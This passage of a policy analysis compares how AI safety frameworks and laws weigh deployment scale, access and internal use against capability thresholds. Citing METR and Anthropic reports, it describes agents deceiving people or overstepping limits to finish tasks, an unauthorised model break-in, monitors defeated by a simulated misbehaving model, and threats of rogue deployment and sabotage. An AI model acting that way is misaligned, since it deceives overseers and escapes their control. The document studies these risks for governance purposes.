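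METR also agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It was concerned that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. It also noted that those tests had missed some mild misbehaviour, which suggested they might have missed more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

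Large-scale use therefore gives a model more chances to do harm, but also gives people more chances to discover that the model is harmful. Anthropic likewise thinks earlier models would have shown warning signs if they had been consistently pursuing dangerous goals. A few weeks without major incidents make frequent and obvious failures unlikely but reveal much less about rare or hidden ones. The January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, for example, came to light only in August, months after METR's review. The break-in didn't happen in public use, so METR's statement was correct, but nobody at the time knew the model's full record.

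Both cases show that a developer can take risk seriously in a model below a threshold. They don't show that such a model was more dangerous than one above the threshold, because Anthropic didn't compare the two. If anything, its ratings suggest the opposite, since it rated Mythos Preview as riskier than the less capable models before it.

### A new rating without a new capability

Anthropic's ratings from the summer of 2026 are the clearest sign that its estimate of misalignment risk can change separately from tested ability. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its AI research threshold and rated the model's alignment risk as very low. It considered Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 in its ability to do AI research. In August, it rated the risk from Mythos 5 and Model 2 as low, one step above very low.

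Anthropic attributes the change to its uncertainty after the break-ins, and no capability result forced it. The company had learned something about how the models behaved with real internet access, but the models hadn't become more dangerous between July and August. It changed the rating before it had studied Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. By then the institute had removed standard internet access from such tests, without changing any model.

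thezvi agreed with the higher rating and gave another reason for it. Anthropic had rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and a total can't be lower than one of its parts.

A model can also cross a threshold while its estimated risk stays low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research, but agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive non-public data. The review rated risk from automating research, not from sabotage, so the two ratings aren't directly comparable. But in both cases, whether the model had crossed the threshold would have been a poor guide on its own to the estimated risk.

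### METR's assessment of four companies

If danger depends on how a company uses its models, one way to study it is to assess the company. METR did this for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and published the results in May as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them.

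METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could get past the safeguards).

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assesses AI agents' means, or capabilities, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Where progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a long hidden plan would need.

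On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. An agent might therefore start an unauthorised process to complete a job without wanting to keep the process running afterwards.

The models' opportunity to cause harm depended partly on the companies' monitors, which had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and defeated its monitors with modest effort. But the researcher's private notes and brainstorming weren't monitored, as a model's written reasoning is. If they had been, the researcher would have been caught almost immediately. METR concluded that the models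 of the time would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a priority.

This result fits the distinction between short plans and long ones. Starting a small rogue deployment may take only a few successful steps and some access, so more agents mean more chances. Keeping it running while determined people tried to stop it would have taken skills that the agents lacked, and METR gives no indication that more agents could have made up for this. However, the exercise covered companies rather than individual models, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies,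 so it can't show whether a weaker, widely used model posed more danger than a stronger one with fewer users.

METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The terms of the companies' cooperation limit what outsiders can conclude from the findings. Until it approved the use of its information, any company could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and says the companies had no right of approval over the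 public report. Jurkovic and colleagues had less independence in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed their review of its misalignment case, although it removed nothing.

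## How safety frameworks and laws take deployment into account

METR assessed whole companies, but most safety policies still start from what one model can do. The clearest exception is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". A usage threshold depends on how people use an AI system, such as how much they rely on it and what they let it access.

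### Anthropic's usage threshold

Only one of the thresholds in Anthropic's table depends on use in this way. It concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and it has three conditions:

1. People rely heavily on the system. The more work they have delegated to it, the more likely it is to meet this condition.
2. The system has extensive access to sensitive assets. Inside an AI company, these would presumably include training data, monitoring software and the results of safety tests.
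3. The system has a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own and to act covertly.

Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The system only needs to be capable of this if something directed it towards that goal, deliberately or by accident. The trigger does not depend on whether the model tends to misbehave, which matters only in the analysis that follows.

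The threshold also doesn't depend on the number of copies. A single agent that writes every safety summary for a company's managers might meet it, while a million copies of a customer-service chatbot with no sensitive access would not. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that major AI companies use extensively, because these could influence how their successors are trained and the evidence about their own safety. It may later apply to systems in government too.

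Meeting the threshold requires little of Anthropic itself, which plans to describe its systems' abilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. It recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry, under which each developer makes a strong argument that its AI systems won't carry out such sabotage. At first the argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the systems can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument should also draw on restricted access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.

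Anthropic's strictest commitments depend on a different threshold, for automated research. If the company had a model above that threshold and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. If it has a model above the threshold, it must also get outside review when it removes important information from a public Risk Report. Neither rule applies to a system that meets only the usage threshold.

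The 2025 version of the policy tied its misalignment commitments to ability alone. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to identify the most immediate misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that the company hadn't yet reached this threshold. Yet Anthropic already thought that the main danger at this level was sabotage by AI systems working inside the company, which depends on the systems' access and the company's reliance on them as well as on their research skill.

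The February 2026 rewrite corrected that mismatch, so the new trigger can cover weaker models than the old one, but it also commits Anthropic to less. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the industry should do.

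Anthropic doesn't define how much reliance or access meets its usage threshold. By contrast, one way to meet its automated research threshold is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The usage threshold doesn't specify a share of work, a number of agents or a list of sensitive systems, so informed people could disagree about whether Claude's 26% share of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 counts as heavy reliance. One advantage of a vague threshold is that a company can't stay just below a number. But outsiders can't easily tell when a system has crossed it, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself.

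Growth in use can also go unreported for months. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater misalignment or research risks than the models it has already analysed. If the company doubled the number of agents running a model it had already analysed, the public would probably not learn of it until the next report.

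### How the other developers' frameworks compare

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its thresholds by ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI applied it to Astra, a model then unreleased. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, based on test results and expert assessments. The number of Astra agents at work was not a factor in that announcement.

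OpenAI's framework takes deployment into account after capability. A model with "High" cyber ability needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misalignment in internal use but found the proposed safeguards inadequate. Putting capability first is also a weakness, because a model with less cyber ability could do most of the company's safety research without triggering this requirement.

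In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws. This framework has risk tiers for loss of control as well as for cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind's framework also starts with capability. In September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced AI research skills, so scale becomes relevant once a model has crossed the capability threshold. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that a year later the company added earlier tiers below its thresholds for weapons and misalignment. An earlier tier gives a developer more time to prepare, but the developer will miss growth in use unless it measures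 that too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the framework to a single model.

Of these three companies, Meta accounts for deployment most fully in the risk rating itself. Under version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model belongs in the lowest risk category only if it couldn't substantially contribute to a catastrophe in any plausible deployment. Meta tests the model with the tools and software planned for its deployment. If Meta later gives the model more affordances, for example by publishing the weights of a model it had kept closed, it updates its report. It also regularly assesses catastrophic risk from its own internal use.

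Meta's framework covers only catastrophes whose effects are immediate or impossible to remedy. The company uses other procedures for harm that builds up gradually. The framework therefore leaves out many of the harms that depend most directly on volume, such as thousands of small failures that are each repairable.

The following table covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and version 2 of Meta's framework. "Trigger" means the factor helps determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards. "Safeguards" means the factor matters only after that decision.

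| Developer | Volume | Access | Delegation | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Indirectly in the trigger, through reliance | Trigger | Trigger | Trigger |
| OpenAI | Safeguards (large-scale internal use) | Safeguards | Safeguards (oversight) | Safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Safeguards (large-scale internal use) | Safeguards | Safeguards (monitoring) | Safeguards |
| Meta | Safeguards (limits on rate of use, for cyber risk) | Trigger (planned tools) | Only as a model's ability to escape monitoring | Trigger, plus separate reports |

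None of the four sets a number of copies or runs at which a model needs a new assessment. Anthropic comes closest by requiring its Risk Reports to cover any unreleased model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

### What the laws count

According to GovAI, company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The laws start from the same idea of a dangerous model, but some take deployment into account more explicitly than the frameworks do.

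The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above a certain amount of training computation. The European Commission can also designate a model below that amount if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, include the model's autonomy, its scalability, the tools it can access and its number of registered end users, as well as its size and training. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the law presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market.

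Even when this presumption applies, the Commission still has to weigh the criteria and decide whether the model poses a systemic risk. The number of business users is also a poor measure of how many agents are running. A company running 30,000 agents with access to its production systems could count as one business user, while 10,000 shops that use a chatbot to write product descriptions would reach the threshold.

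The Act is harder to apply to models that a company uses only internally. Its recitals, which explain how to interpret the law, exclude a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased research model, but a regulator could answer that the model is essential because it helps build the products the company sells.

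The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers define risk tiers by capability and may also use propensity, risk estimates or other measures. When they analyse a risk, they should also consider what the Code calls affordances: access to tools and computing power, the ability to run in parallel, the level of human oversight, the number of users and interactions with other AI systems. The Code doesn't attach numbers to these factors, but developers may have to update their risk report if a model's affordances or use change materially.

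California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to someone else, so it treats internal use separately. A large developer must explain how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". It must also explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must send the state a summary of its assessments of this risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

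SB 53 doesn't say how much use counts as extensive. Its definition of catastrophic risk also requires that more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, come from a single incident. If a model's copies caused 10,000 unrelated losses of $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. If one faulty update caused all the losses, a court might treat them as a single incident.

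| Law or code, as first adopted | Volume | Access | Delegation | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Trigger (users and reach) | Trigger (tools) | Trigger (autonomy) | Largely outside, if purely internal |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk analysis | Risk analysis | Risk analysis | Risk analysis during development |
| California's SB 53 | Only as "extensive" internal use | Not separately | In the definition of some harms | Safeguards and reporting |

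A "trigger" in Annex XIII is a factor that the Commission considers in its decision, not an automatic limit. Under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework, so the state may never be able to enforce a factor that the developer omits.

These policies combine several ways of taking deployment into account. Each one works for some harms and misses others.

### Testing with the widest plausible access

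Before release, a developer can test a model with every tool that users might plausibly give it and set safeguards according to the results. The developer doesn't have to know how many customers the model will have.

The number of attempts can affect the outcome of Meta's cybersecurity tests. Meta first gives a model simple hacking challenges and measures how often it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the rate is below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the model's risk from the hacking scenarios these challenges cover is no higher than moderate. A model with a 12% chance of solving any challenge on each independent attempt would succeed within ten attempts 72% of the time, which is below the limit. Within 50 attempts, it would succeed 99.8% of the time.

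Those challenges have few defences, so solving all of them wouldn't prove that the model could cause a catastrophe. Extra attempts also make no difference if the model always solves some challenges and never solves others. But a developer that expects customers to make thousands of attempts should check whether more attempts change the result.

More attempts still wouldn't test delegation. For that, testers would have to reproduce a customer's review process, including its tired reviewers and its backlog.

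What counts as "plausible" can also change. A test based on the internal access that Anthropic allowed in 2025 would have been outdated within a year, even for the same model. Testers could avoid this by assuming administrator access to everything, but a model that only summarises public documents might then need the same safeguards as one that runs a power company's computers. Testing at several levels of access would be fairer, as long as the developer approved the model only for the levels it passed.

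### Triggers based on use or access

A usage trigger can take effect when a company gives an old model new work, so it fits the argument about deployment better than a capability threshold does. However, its designer has to decide how to combine its conditions.

Suppose a regulator requires safeguards for any deployment with at least 1 million runs a year and important access in at least 5% of them. The rule covers a company with 1 million runs, 50,000 of which (5%) have important access. It exempts a company with 100 million runs if only 4% have important access, even though that is 4 million runs, 80 times as many.

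The regulator could instead count only the runs with important access. A translation service with 100 million runs and no access to anything sensitive would then count as zero, whereas a limit on volume alone would burden this harmless use. The risk formula supports this approach because it multiplies runs by access.

Measuring the scale of a deployment requires deciding what to count. Counting sessions can mislead, because one agent can do in a single week-long run the same job that another does in a thousand short sessions. Counting actions, such as payments or changes to a live database, would be harder to manipulate, but an action that deletes one record would count the same as one that deletes them all. Official permissions also understate an agent's access if it finds a stray password.

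Developers can count these things more easily on their own systems than on their customers'. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that it knew less about how other organisations used its models than about its own use. A customer knows what its agents can access, but has no reason to tell the developer. Reliance is even harder to measure because it depends on what people no longer do or check. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how much AI research their systems perform, how well people and monitors oversee agents' actions, and how they divide their computing power. These measures would help with a usage threshold for AI companies, but not with one for hospitals or banks.

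### Assessing a whole company at regular intervals

A company can also examine everything it does, including its unreleased models, every few months. Anthropic does this in its Risk Reports, and METR took the same approach with four companies. This lets assessors add up risks that would look acceptable one model at a time. For example, if a company runs five models that are each just below a threshold, and all five can change the same training data, testing each model separately would miss their combined effect.

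Anthropic's automated research threshold already applies partly to the company as a whole, not only to individual models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10, 2026, in which the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the pace of research at the company and the earlier statement concerns one model.

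A finding about a whole company doesn't show which deployment to restrict. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause delays the risk from wide use of new models, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of copies of older models or limit what agents do inside the company.

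Assessments also become outdated between reports. If a company's computing power grew as fast as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did in 2025, it could run more than twice as many copies after six months. The company could report more often, but a thorough assessment takes time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post interpreting the company's 186-page report for security specialists, mentions a gap in Anthropic's automatic filters that had lasted eleven months before the company disclosed it. A capability test of a new model wouldn't have revealed such a gap, and even a review every six months can find it late.

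Outside reviewers depend on what the company will let them publish. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it, but readers can't check the missing evidence.

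### Authorising a deployment's full operating limits

Another approach is to approve a deployment instead of a model. The authorisation would specify what the agents may do, how many may act at once, how much harm they could do before someone checks their work, and who can stop them. The operator would need a new authorisation to exceed any of these limits.

Suppose a shop uses 50 agents to issue refunds of up to €200 each. If every agent can issue 100 refunds an hour, a shared fault could cost the shop €1 million in an hour, despite the limit on each refund. A shared limit of €20,000 in unreviewed refunds would stop all the agents after 100 refunds of the maximum size. This protects the shop whether one agent fails or all 50 do, and the shop doesn't have to estimate how likely either is.

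The limit must apply to all the agents together, because 50 separate allowances of €20,000 would again total €1 million. The software that tracks the total must also be outside the agents' control, since an agent that could reset the total would have no limit.

These limits suit harms that people can count in advance, such as payments, deleted records or emails to customers. They help much less with misleading safety summaries, because a single one can cause the harm. The authorisation for such work would have to require someone to check the original results.

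A strict limit can also cause harm. If an airline cancels hundreds of flights, its agents may need to issue thousands of refunds, and the limit would delay refunds to people who urgently need the money. An operator could allow higher limits in emergencies, but an agent or employee in a hurry might treat too many situations as emergencies. Small businesses would also struggle if they needed a regulator's approval for every new tool. One solution is to let operators set their own limits for reversible work and require outside approval only for deployments with dangerous access.

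### Splitting deployments and counting open-weight copies

An operator can avoid a limit by dividing its work. If a rule applies above 1,000 agents, a company could run 600 in each of two subsidiaries, or 600 on each of two models. EU banking rules address a similar problem. They generally limit a bank's exposure to any client, or group of connected clients, to 25% of its core capital, so a borrower can't avoid the limit by applying through several companies it controls.

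The right way to group AI agents when applying a limit depends on the danger. Counting all copies of one model together would help with flaws that the copies share. Counting all agents that one company controls would catch a company that divides its work between models. But several companies' agents might have access to the same hospital database, and the hospital may be the only one able to see the total. A regulator that used just one of these groupings would leave a way around the limit.

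Companies can also split a large change into small ones over time. Meta presumes that a minor modification leaves a model in the same risk category, and it requires a new report only for significant changes. This prevents endless reassessment and stops developers from escaping a model's safeguards by altering it slightly. But a developer that added one minor tool each month could give a model far more access within a year without any single step seeming significant. Comparing each updated model with the version that was last fully assessed would solve this.

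Limits on the number of copies are much harder to enforce for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run them, and the developer can't later reduce the number of copies or take back access. The number of copies running is also hard to estimate from downloads, because one person may download a model and never use it, while a hosting company may run thousands of copies from a single download.

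A developer can still test for the worst plausible use before it publishes a model's weights. Meta's framework calls for tests in which people retrain the model, because outsiders could do the same after release. Regulators could also ask large cloud companies how many copies they host, though this would miss private hardware and might require the companies to inspect their customers' work. The owners of databases, payment systems and code repositories have more direct control, because they can limit what any agent does on their systems, whatever model it runs and however many copies exist.
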